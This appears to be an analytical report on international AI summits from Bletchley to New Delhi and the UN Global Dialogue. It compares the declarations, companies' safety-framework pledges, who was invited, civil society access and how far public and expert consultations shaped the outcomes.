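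METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the safety frameworks that companies promised to publish. Four companies joined after Seoul, bringing the number of signatories to 20. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of them had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The signatories without one included Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

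METR also found that nine of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting the release of a model and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The framework of the Canadian company Cohere had neither.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that four of those six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, a condition that is not in the Seoul text. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concerns. But anyone can check this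 finding by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' documents.

Companies also made promises in New Delhi, on different subjects. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes two voluntary commitments, one to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, and one on multilingual AI.

### Rights and present harms

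None of the five texts contains the word "discrimination" or "surveillance", two of the main complaints of the present-harms camp. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest, with its references to fairness and bias.

The Seoul ministers mentioned human rights twice. One mention is in a passage on weapons, where they affirmed that states should act consistently with international law. The other is in a passage on AI's benefits, where they listed protecting human rights among the things AI could help with. Neither passage offers much support to campaigners against police use of facial recognition.

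The Paris statement was better than the earlier texts. In it, governments wanted AI to be "human rights based" and called for a "global reflection" on subjects including human rights law, gender equality and consumer protection. They also made it a priority to avoid market concentration, which concerns groups such as the AI Now Institute and which none of the earlier texts raised. The governments set out aims and subjects for discussion but did not specify anything a government should forbid. A note in the copy published by Digital Watch limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which excludes military uses.

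The New Delhi Declaration does not mention rights. Its long list of endorsers, which includes Iran, Myanmar and Russia, may be part of the reason, but not all of it, because China and Saudi Arabia had accepted three mentions of human rights at Bletchley. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, saw the broad support as a bad sign. In Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, Kak calls the text "another round of generic voluntary promises" and argues that American approval shows the agenda suits the industry.

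### Work

The declarations contained almost nothing about work until the ministers' text from Seoul. The Bletchley declaration listed "employment" among the areas where AI operates, and the Seoul leaders' text did not mention work. The Seoul ministers wanted to train workers to use AI and to "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety", but they put these aims under innovation.

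In Paris, governments made the future of work one of six priorities. They recognised a need for a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, workplaces and training. They also mentioned working conditions and "social dialogue", the usual term for talks between unions, employers and governments. Unions use these terms themselves, but the sentence is about using AI to foster social dialogue and does not give unions a say over how employers use AI.

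On work, the New Delhi declaration kept only training. Governments took note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a "playbook" on workforce development, to prepare people for an economy driven by AI. The declaration omits job losses, working conditions and social dialogue. Work therefore stayed on the agenda, but the emphasis moved from what governments should study and negotiate to how workers should adapt.

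### The environment and the digital divide

Governments at Bletchley said AI could help with climate change and clean energy, but did not mention the energy AI consumes. Ministers in Seoul mentioned it and encouraged companies to use low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres. In Paris, governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and described their discussions as the first summit talks on AI and energy. In New Delhi, governments acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but responded only with voluntary principles on efficiency. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "climate" or "environment".

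The digital divide, the gap between people and countries that have access to digital technology and those that don't, is the only subject that got more attention at each successive summit. Governments at Bletchley mentioned it in part of a sentence. The Seoul ministers committed to AI education and wanted joint research with developing countries. In Paris it was first on the list of priorities. In New Delhi, access to AI came straight after the preamble and ran through most of the text, although the phrase "digital divide" no longer appeared.

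Campaigners may have contributed to this growth, but it is easy to explain without them. Many more developing countries endorsed the New Delhi text than the Bletchley one, and their governments want affordable AI for their own reasons.

### What became of the promises

A promise is concrete if an outsider can later check whether someone kept it. Few of the governments' promises pass that test.

| Promise | Who made it | What followed |
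|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 | Governments at Bletchley | The Seoul summit took place |
| Support an international research network on frontier AI safety | Governments at Bletchley | The Seoul leaders planned a network among "key partners"; the Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention it |
| Develop proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | Ministers in Seoul | The Paris text does not mention them |
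| Publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit | 16 companies in Seoul, later 20 | 12 of the 20 had done so by December 2025 |
| Run a platform for public-interest AI | Nine founding countries in Paris | The New Delhi text does not mention it |
| Start a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance | Governments in Paris | The UN set up both; the New Delhi text mentions neither |

The gaps in the last column show that governments rarely used one summit to report on the promises of the one before. Paris was a partial exception, where governments noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits but did not assess them. The gaps do not prove failure, because work can continue without a mention in the next declaration.

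*From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, finds the last omission in the table particularly striking. The panel and the dialogue are meant to become the UN's main venues for AI governance, and many of the governments at the New Delhi summit had committed to them in Paris a year earlier.

The New Delhi Declaration contains few commitments to follow up. Governments "take note" of seven schemes and documents, and otherwise promise little more than to foster shared understanding and keep cooperating. Outside organisations have been left to check earlier promises. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, says in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that it will track the commitments from all four summits.

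### Civil society in the texts

The governments at Bletchley listed civil society, companies and academics among those who would need to work together on AI safety, but gave civil society no task. The Seoul leaders also named it as a partner and promised to include "a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about AI governance.

The Seoul ministers went furthest by naming civil society as a partner in identifying the risk thresholds, which gave it a task and a deadline. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the plan as a first step towards global standards. The companies' text was more guarded. It requires each company to explain how, "if at all", it involves governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing its risks, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

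The first sentence of the Paris statement names representatives of civil society as participants in the summit. Digital Watch's copy also lists several non-governmental signatories, including Partnership on AI, the American digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, and BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations. The French and Canadian lists include no such bodies. If Digital Watch's list is right, the Paris statement is the only one of the five texts that civil society groups could sign, although governments had already agreed the wording.

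The New Delhi declaration refers twice, in general terms, to a "multistakeholder" approach but does not name civil society. It describes the participants as countries and international organisations, although the summit was open to the public.

The draft of the Paris statement that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February 2025 included a sentence about having "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", work that civil society had taken part in. The final statement replaces it with a vaguer sentence in which governments take note of discussions in other international bodies. This is the only substantive change between the two versions.

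A working group met for seven months before the summit to do the mapping. According to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The governments removed the statement's only reference to this joint work in the last days before they adopted it. A government may have objected to the map, or the drafters may have thought it unfinished. The two versions of the statement don't show the reason, and only the messages between delegations in those days would show whether anyone defended the sentence.

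## Who was invited, and to which sessions

Guest lists and programmes show who had a chance to talk to governments at the summits. The UK government published lists of organisations for Bletchley and Seoul. For Paris and New Delhi, most of the evidence comes from attendees and one count of the New Delhi programme.

### Two guest lists

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 bodies under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 governments besides Britain's and seven international organisations. These total 120, more than the 100 people CSIS gives as the cap on attendance. The government last updated the list the day before the summit opened, so it shows who the hosts expected, not necessarily who came.

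The table sorts the 46 by their main work, along with the nine academic and civil society bodies on the equivalent list for Seoul, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Type of body | Bletchley | Seoul | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and their institutes | 17 | 2 | Oxford, Stanford, Seoul National University |
| Research institutes, academies and research funders | 9 | 2 | Alan Turing Institute, Royal Society, Mila |
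| Groups mainly concerned with frontier risks | 7 | 2 | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI |
| Groups mainly concerned with present harms | 5 | 2 | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Think tanks and others | 8 | 1 | Carnegie Endowment, RAND, Partnership on AI |
| **All academic and civil society bodies** | **46** | **9** | |
| **Companies and industry bodies** | **40** | **18** | |

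More than half of the 46 organisations were universities or research bodies. The frontier-risk camp slightly outnumbered the present-harms camp, but that lead depends on how one sorts a few organisations. For example, RAND also studies the risk of AI helping with biological weapons, and the Ada Lovelace Institute works on both sets of problems. The list names institutions and not people, so the universities could have shifted the balance either way. The guest from Berkeley could have been Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, or someone who studies biased algorithms.

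The frontier-risk camp also had guests listed under industry, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, 34 of the 40 industry bodies were technology companies and half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States.

The Bletchley list includes techUK, the British trade association for technology companies, but no trade union. Amnesty International and PauseAI are not on it either.

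In Seoul the number of companies and industry bodies fell by about half, while the number of academic and civil society bodies fell by four-fifths, to nine, six of which had been on the Bletchley list. Most of the groups that had pressed Britain about present harms were absent, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but so were the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI. As at Bletchley, the list included no union.

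The categories are loose. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in the United Arab Emirates that builds its own AI models, was listed under academia and civil society at Bletchley and under industry in Seoul. The Seoul list also doesn't match the endorsements of the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand endorsed the statement but are not on the list, while China is on the list but did not endorse it.

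### Guests and wording

The declarations don't show that groups on these lists got more of what they wanted than groups left off them. The Seoul ministers wrote about training workers and reducing the burden on employees, although no union was on the list. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League were on the Bletchley list, but governments there promised no new action on bias. The Future of Life Institute was on both lists, but governments dropped frontier AI from the Paris statement.

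Hosts also choose guests to suit the agenda. Britain presumably chose to focus on frontier AI before it sent invitations. If so, the seven frontier-risk groups were at Bletchley because of the agenda, and their attendance did not create it. They may have helped create it earlier, but that can't be determined from a guest list.

Attendance data are more useful for ruling out routes of influence than for showing influence. A union that was not at Bletchley could not have persuaded a minister in person there, so any influence it had must have come through other routes, such as letters, the press or earlier meetings. For the same reason, it matters which sessions the invited groups could enter.

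### Who was in the room with the leaders

On the second day at Bletchley, a group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outside evaluations took place, while companies remained responsible for devising and carrying out their own tests. The statement on safety testing, which the UK government wrote as chair, lists ten of the 28 governments at the summit and ten of the 40 industry bodies as participants, but none of the 46 academic and civil society bodies. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, was on the summit's guest list but is not among the participants listed.

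Thirty industry bodies were also absent, so the session was closed to most companies as well as to campaigners. But the companies left out could expect OpenAI or Google to share some of their interests. The statement does not show that any participant was there to represent workers or people harmed by AI.

The evidence for Seoul is thinner because the participants list does not separate the leaders' video meeting from the ministers' meeting the next day. The list therefore doesn't show whether any of the nine academic and civil society bodies heard the leaders' discussion or spoke in it.

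DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) notes that the French hosts of the Paris summit placed particular emphasis on including civil society. But it found that civil society organisations had great difficulty getting tickets, and that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. It adds that only governments had input into the final statement. Konstantinos Komaitis published the analysis on the day the summit closed, and its claim about the statement needs some care because working groups with civil society members had met for months beforehand. Showing that nothing from these groups reached the text would require comparing their papers with the drafts.

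Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, agree that access to the main Paris summit was restricted. They report that access was also restricted in New Delhi, where civil society could not attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Alanoca and Okolo relay a complaint from Alondra Nelson that civil society was excluded on the same day, which she gives as the fourth day, 19 February.

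Hickok and colleagues work for the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Their complaint is more believable because they had reason to be polite about the summit, having run an event in New Delhi for more than 400 people, and because they give India credit for putting civil society sessions on the official programme. Security may explain part of the exclusion, as it did in Copenhagen in 2009, when observers lost their places as the leaders arrived. But technology executives were allowed to stay at the India summit, although security did not require their presence either.

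Hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but rarely let it help set the agenda or make decisions, a pattern that has been called a "participation paradox".

### What 600,000 participants means

Attendance figures measure different things at different summits. The thousand or more participants in Paris include people who did not attend the closed session on the second day, and the 600,000 recorded in New Delhi were visitors to an event more like a trade fair.

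Computing's *On the ground at India's AI Impact Summit* describes the first few days as apparently accessible to all, with long queues at the women's security checks and busloads of women from rural villages. Seeing the technology may well have been worthwhile for those women, but it gave them no say in the declaration. Shortly before the summit, Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026) gave its dates as 19 and 20 February in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, which suggests that they regarded the two days with the leaders as the summit proper and the rest as a festival around it. Alanoca and Okolo cite the figure of 600,000 "recorded participants" but do not explain whether someone who came on three days counts once or three times.

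A better measure would be how many people from outside government and business attended a session where governments were deciding something. Judging by the names in the chair's statement, none did on the second day at Bletchley. The hosts of the other summits don't seem to have published this number.

The dates also affected who could come. Nelson pointed out that the New Delhi summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. China still endorsed the declaration, so the overlap probably mattered more to researchers and small organisations than to governments, which can order officials to travel. Cost was another obstacle, with some Delhi hotel rooms reaching $6,000 a night.

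### Counting the New Delhi programme

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed 793 public events to gauge who controlled the New Delhi programme. Its founder, Gupta (2026), reports in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of them. The bodies included India's technology ministry and the technology departments of states such as Goa and Telangana. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent.

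That leaves roughly a quarter for everyone else, including universities, think tanks, international organisations and charities. Gupta does not break down this remainder, so civil society's share is unknown. The remainder could be larger if events run jointly by a ministry and a company were counted under both headings.

In what he calls a "rough keyword analysis", Gupta also found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" filled the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries. He gives no counts, and titles are a crude guide, since a session on AI in public services might discuss caste at length without naming it in the title. Still, the result fits the declaration, which does not mention rights.

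Gupta points out that the programme had a "CEO Roundtable" and a "Leaders' Plenary", but nothing of similar standing for unions, human rights defenders or marginalised communities. He argues that this put companies on a par with governments. He also links the small presence of Indian civil society to the shrinking freedom of rights groups in India, which would have kept some of them away regardless of the programme.

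Gupta published the mapping on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, so it describes the plan for the summit, which may differ from what took place. It covers only New Delhi, and without the same count for Paris, it can't show whether civil society's share rose or fell.

Other writers have repeated the finding, which makes it look better supported than it is. In *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) uses the foundation's analysis to argue that India's talk of "democratising" AI did not create more space for rights, privacy or fairness. Alanoca and Okolo then cite Sinha. All three articles rely on one campaigning group's count, which would be easy to check because the events were public.

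Alanoca and Okolo also object to the scheduling of the only all-women panel, which included Nelson and Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a critical book on OpenAI. It was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day. This is one panel out of hundreds, and some panel had to come last. It would be stronger evidence if critical panels in general got worse rooms and times than company-run panels, which the foundation's list of events could help to test.

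### Reviewing the International AI Safety Report

Groups without a place among the leaders could still try to influence the evidence those leaders saw. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, now called the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February, in time for the New Delhi summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat.

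Subject experts read early drafts of the report. A combined draft then goes to a panel of people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". They have full discretion over the content, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

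The 2026 edition names 30 civil society reviewers and 18 from industry. Only eight of the 30 had been on the Bletchley guest list, so the review brought in many organisations that the summits had not, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, Digital Futures Lab in India and the Dutch group Algorithm Audit. "Civil society" is again used loosely, since one of the 30 is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. The list again includes no union, although the report has a section on how AI affects the labour market.

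Reviewing the International AI Safety Report was of limited use to those focused on present harms, because the 2026 edition no longer covers several of their concerns. The first edition, in January 2025, dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The second concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable models. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation" and to a wish not to duplicate the work of a new UN scientific panel. Some reviewers may have asked for this, but the report's account of its process does not record who asked for what.

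Members of the writing team probably have more influence than people who can only comment. Several of the writers work for organisations concerned with frontier risks, such as SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Apollo Research, and none is listed as working for a union or a rights organisation. Even so, the groups concerned with frontier risks got little from the summit that followed. That month, governments received a long assessment of the dangers of advanced AI but endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "risk".

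### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created it in August 2025 as a yearly meeting for all 193 member states and for companies, academics and civil society. It is separate from the summit series but makes a useful comparison because its admission rules were public.

People from NGOs, universities and companies had to send a copy of their passport or national identity document and a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of their organisation or department. The United Nations did not admit individuals without an organisation, and its staff reviewed every request. Registration closed on 25 June, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Companies could register directly, which the UN climate talks do not allow. Unlike at those talks, admission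 to one meeting does not secure a place at the next, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, warns against assuming that it does. The guide rates the forum "partly open".

The organisers used voluntary contributions to offer travel support to selected participants from developing countries. Although the meeting was meant to be global, the United Nations' *FAQ* lists only four contributors: two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

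Sources disagree on how many people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's FAQ gives over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* repeats those numbers from the official summary. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries in its account of a talk with the co-chairs that same week. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and cites the UN's FAQ, so the UN may have revised its figure. The highest count is almost twice the lowest, even though the meeting lasted only two days and had a registration system. Attendance figures for the AI summits, which nobody has checked in this way, deserve at least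 as much caution.

Civil society had a more formal place in Geneva than at any of the AI summits. A member state and a non-governmental representative co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions, one of which was on human rights. Heads of delegation gave national statements in a separate segment, but governments and other participants met in a joint plenary on the last afternoon. At that plenary, Chima spoke for the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups in over 60 countries, and told the delegates that the development of AI "is not inevitable" (Chima, 2026, *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*).

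Organisations and individuals sent in 1,532 written submissions before the meeting. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent more of them than any other group and that over half came from Asia and Africa. (This is Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, not the Gupta who wrote about New Delhi.) Aneja and Gupta criticise the lack of a formal way for this evidence to shape the Dialogue's priorities, which senior state officials largely set. Participants at the Global Network Initiative's meeting also asked for more openness about how the organisers chose the agenda and used the submissions.

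The UN could be this open partly because governments had no text to negotiate. The Dialogue ends in a summary written by its two co-chairs. Global Partners Digital thinks this reduces the summary's political weight. It also seems to have made the summary more favourable to rights groups than a negotiated text would have been. The co-chairs listed the protection of human rights as an area of emerging agreement, yet EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, or in the statements of Japan and Türkiye. If those governments had been negotiating the text, human rights might have been left out, as they were in New Delhi.

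However, civil society groups can't take much credit for putting rights on the Dialogue's agenda, because the General Assembly had named human rights as one of seven themes in the August 2025 resolution, months before the call for submissions.

Other demands made less progress. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of groups from developing countries, used their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) to ask for publicly owned computing power and action against "corporate impunity". The UN's list of the co-chairs' areas of agreement includes the shortage of computing power in poorer countries, which those countries' governments had also complained about, but not holding companies to account. The United States, home to most of the companies concerned, was absent from the meeting, according to Aneja and Gupta.

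## Official consultations and what became of their advice

Before several of the AI summits, the host asked outsiders what the meeting should achieve. These consultations are better evidence of outsiders' influence than a guest list, because the organisers record what people asked for and anyone can compare it with what governments did afterwards.

### Bletchley

The UK government organised 24 events before its summit and published a summary of them, last updated on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. It worked with the Royal Society and the British Academy (the national academies for the sciences and for the humanities and social sciences), the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, techUK and the Founders Forum, a network of technology entrepreneurs. It also held round tables with business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks. Ministers attended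 most of the events, and hundreds of people and organisations took part, but the summary names no union or rights group.

The government had published five objectives for the summit before it invited these views, so participants were commenting on a meeting already focused on frontier AI and had little chance of changing its subject.

According to the consultation summary, participants broadly agreed with the government's choice of risks but tried to widen the agenda to include bias and discrimination, disinformation, online fraud and autonomous weapons. Some also worried that AI could threaten jobs, especially in the creative industries, even if companies deployed it safely. This concern fit awkwardly into a safety summit, because tests for dangerous abilities don't measure whether a model will put people out of work.

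Civil servants wrote the summary and did not attribute the views in it. The government acknowledged that any point might come from many participants or from just one. The "broad" agreement on frontier risks is therefore the host's own judgment of what participants thought.

The government responded to concerns about social harms by assigning them to the new AI Safety Institute, while the summit would still focus on frontier risks. The institute would examine a range of risks, "from social harms like bias and disinformation" to cyber attacks and biological weapons. The government's examples did not include jobs. Participants who had raised bias in 2023 had therefore secured a promise of research. About 15 months later, in February 2025, the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias.

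One piece of advice does match a result of the summit. The summary describes a need for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risks, and governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. But the summary adds that Britain "would be well placed to lead on this", which sounds more like a minister's view than a participant's. The government may have been reporting support for something it already meant to propose.

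### Paris: what the public voted for

France ran a much larger exercise. In September 2024 five organisations opened a consultation in partnership with the French presidency, announced in *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024). The organisers were the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, the French National Digital Council, the nonprofit The Future Society, and Make.org, which runs online consultations. Members of the public could propose ideas and vote on them, and experts and organisations could send written contributions. The organisers planned to present a summary to the summit team in December. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported the project.

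The organisers' report on the public part of the consultation, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counts 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes, or about ten votes each. The organisers accepted 502 of the 575 proposals they received. Participants could vote for or against a proposal, or vote neutral.

The organisers then classed a proposal as popular if more than 63 per cent of its votes were in favour, and as controversial if fewer than 55 per cent were in favour and more than 20 per cent were against. They grouped similar proposals together, which produced 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

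In the online results, also titled *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, the most popular idea was to monitor the spread of AI and better define its role in society, with 86 per cent agreement. It combined 34 proposals, many of them about keeping AI under human control. The next most popular ideas were common global rules on ethics (85 per cent), protecting democracies from disinformation and interference (84 per cent) and stronger laws (81 per cent). Voters also supported keeping AI out of some fields, such as recruitment and weapons, and preparing for job losses.

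Some participants wanted to stop AI altogether. The organisers classed this idea as controversial under their rules, but more people supported it than opposed it. A proposal to stop using AI received 49 per cent support and 39 per cent opposition, and a proposal to ban it outright received 44 and 38 per cent. These voters went further than PauseAI, which wants to halt only the development of the most powerful models.

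The voters chose to take part, so the percentages do not describe public opinion. People aged 55 and over cast 53 per cent of the votes but make up 42 per cent of the comparison population. People aged 16 to 44 also make up 42 per cent of that population but cast only 29 per cent of the votes. The organisers took the population figures from INSEE, the French statistics office, although they had invited people from around the world to take part in English or French.

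The Paris statement does not match these votes well. Governments put access to AI first among their priorities, as the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada shows, but voters were divided over making AI free so that everyone could use it. Voters were also divided over using AI to tackle problems such as food shortages and homelessness, which is close to the "public interest AI" that France made the centre of its summit. They supported protection against sudden job losses but split over general retraining programmes, the approach that governments preferred in New Delhi a year later. The statement contains nothing equivalent to the idea with the most support, closer monitoring and human control.

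Despite this mismatch, the governments may have been right. Many represented countries where people have little access to AI, and an online vote that drew heavily on older people, perhaps mostly in France, is a poor guide to what those countries need. But the vote probably did not set the priorities.

### Paris: what the experts proposed

The Future Society ran the expert part of the consultation and heard from more than 200 contributors in universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. It distilled their advice into 15 proposed deliverables on governance, safety standards, education, the environment and uses of AI in the public interest.

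Some of the proposals were specific enough that readers could check whether they were adopted. Contributors wanted clear thresholds at which oversight would begin and a report card on whether AI companies had kept their commitments. They also asked for an international task force on disruption to jobs, a public "GreenAI Leaderboard", and mandatory efficiency standards.

After the summit, The Future Society compared the outcome with the recommendations and reported that the summit had implemented 55 per cent of them. The successes included Current AI (a new foundation for AI in the public interest) and a network of observatories on AI and work, while the failures included risk thresholds and company accountability.

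The observatories have continued since the summit. OECD's *AI Work labs* (2026) describes a network run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO). One member is a set of research labs that tries to bring out the views of workers who are not managers. Arborus (2026), a French organisation that promotes equality at work, scheduled a conference session on the network's first year. The European Trade Union Confederation's deputy general secretary was a speaker in the session before it.

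Current AI is a foundation set up to make grants for projects in the public interest. It began with $400 million from the French government, other countries, philanthropies and companies, and hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). Google and Salesforce were "core partners".

Thresholds were already missing from a 30 January 2025 draft of the statement, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer reproduces in full in its article *Leaked*.

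Outsiders did some of the checking that the experts had wanted from governments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a civil society tracker of the 16 companies that made commitments in Seoul. After the February deadline, the tracker's organisers found that six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Newspapers and campaign groups can use these findings, but the companies did not have to answer to any government for them.

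### How much the 55 per cent means

The Future Society helped organise the consultation, drew up its recommendations, and then marked the summit against them. It had reason to be generous, because a high mark makes the consultation look worthwhile, but also to be strict, because it wanted governments to do more. Its executive director, Nicolas Moës, told Transformer before the summit that the planned observatory on AI's energy use was an "important step forward" and in line with the consultation, but called for stronger international efforts against systemic risks. The score could be biased in either direction, so someone who took no part in the consultation would need to repeat the marking.

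The percentage cannot be a simple count of the 15 deliverables, because eight out of 15 is 53 per cent and nine is 60. The Future Society must have given partial credit or used a different list. Partial credit is reasonable, but it involves a lot of judgement. The experts asked for a task force on disruption to jobs, and governments created a network that studies it. The experts also wanted mandatory efficiency standards and a leaderboard, and only the leaderboard appeared. One person could score these requests as half met and another as missed.

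A single percentage also hides differences in difficulty, since it is much easier for a government to welcome an observatory than to agree on the point at which a company must stop developing a model. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025), written by three people from The Future Society and one from the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, offers a more useful judgement than the score. It credits the summit with the foundation, the workforce observatories and an energy leaderboard, but warns that major risks will probably stay unchecked without enforceable rules.

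The biggest weakness is the word "implemented", which describes what happened after people gave advice but not whether they had any part in it.

### What France had already planned

Current AI is the clearest example of a recommendation that France did not need. In March 2024, six months before the consultation opened, the government-appointed Artificial Intelligence Commission proposed an international fund for public interest AI with a budget of €500 million a year in its report *Our AI* (2024). One of the commission's co-chairs, Anne Bouverot, then became President Macron's special envoy for the summit. At a hearing on 5 February 2025, the chair of the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee said that she had recently spoken of a foundation with €2.5 billion over five years, which is the same amount per year (*Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025).

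The sum is a round number, so this could be a coincidence. But the idea, the sum and one of the people behind them were in place before any citizen voted.

Bouverot described the plan publicly in July 2024 on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024). She said the main deliverable would be about public interest AI. The summit already had a track on work, and she wanted to draw examples from countries such as Germany, where unions discuss technological change with employers and governments. She also thought the summit should "take stock" of existing voluntary commitments rather than add new ones.

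The organisers of the consultation published the public's answers on 21 November. By then, according to the French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, a contact group of more than 200 people had been working on public interest AI since June. Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy on the subject, led the group. Fortune reports that he was also the chief executive of the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic initiative that helped to pay for the foundation. So a charitable funder probably influenced the summit's main product, but as part of the host's team.

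It is less clear whether the experts' advice influenced the work observatories. The commission had already recommended investing in analysis of how AI affects the number and quality of jobs, so the idea was in circulation early on. Bouverot didn't mention a network of observatories in July, and the press kit describes it as work in progress shortly before the summit. The experts' advice could have strengthened it, but unions had other ways to press for it. Bouverot said in the podcast that she was meeting some of their representatives, and unions and employers were among the nearly 40 members of the summit's group on work.

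If the consultation influenced any proposal, it was most likely the energy observatory. Bouverot acknowledged AI's energy use in July but proposed no observatory. The idea appears in the January draft, after the experts had sent their advice, so they could have influenced it. But the summit team had also collected the views of more than 150 organisations in 20 countries on sustainable AI, and the International Energy Agency, which was to run the observatory with the host's support, had its own interest in the subject. Choosing between these explanations would require the summit team's papers from November and December.

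| What contributors wanted | What came out of Paris | Earlier evidence of the same idea |
|---|---|---|
| AI projects in the public interest | Current AI, with $400 million at the start | The French commission proposed a fund in March 2024 |
| A task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories | The commission wanted more analysis of jobs in March 2024; work was a summit track by July |
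| A leaderboard and mandatory efficiency standards | A leaderboard and an energy observatory, but no mandatory standards | Bouverot spoke of energy use in July 2024, but not of these measures |
| Clear risk thresholds | Nothing in the statement | Ministers in Seoul had planned proposals in May 2024 |
| A report card on companies | Governments noted the companies' commitments | Bouverot wanted to take stock of them in July 2024 |

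The advice was most successful where France already wanted the same thing. France had little enthusiasm for thresholds. In July 2024, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) reported that France had already given frontier risks a lower priority. On Pouget's reading, the French commission's report treated those risks largely as hype that established companies could use to keep out competitors.

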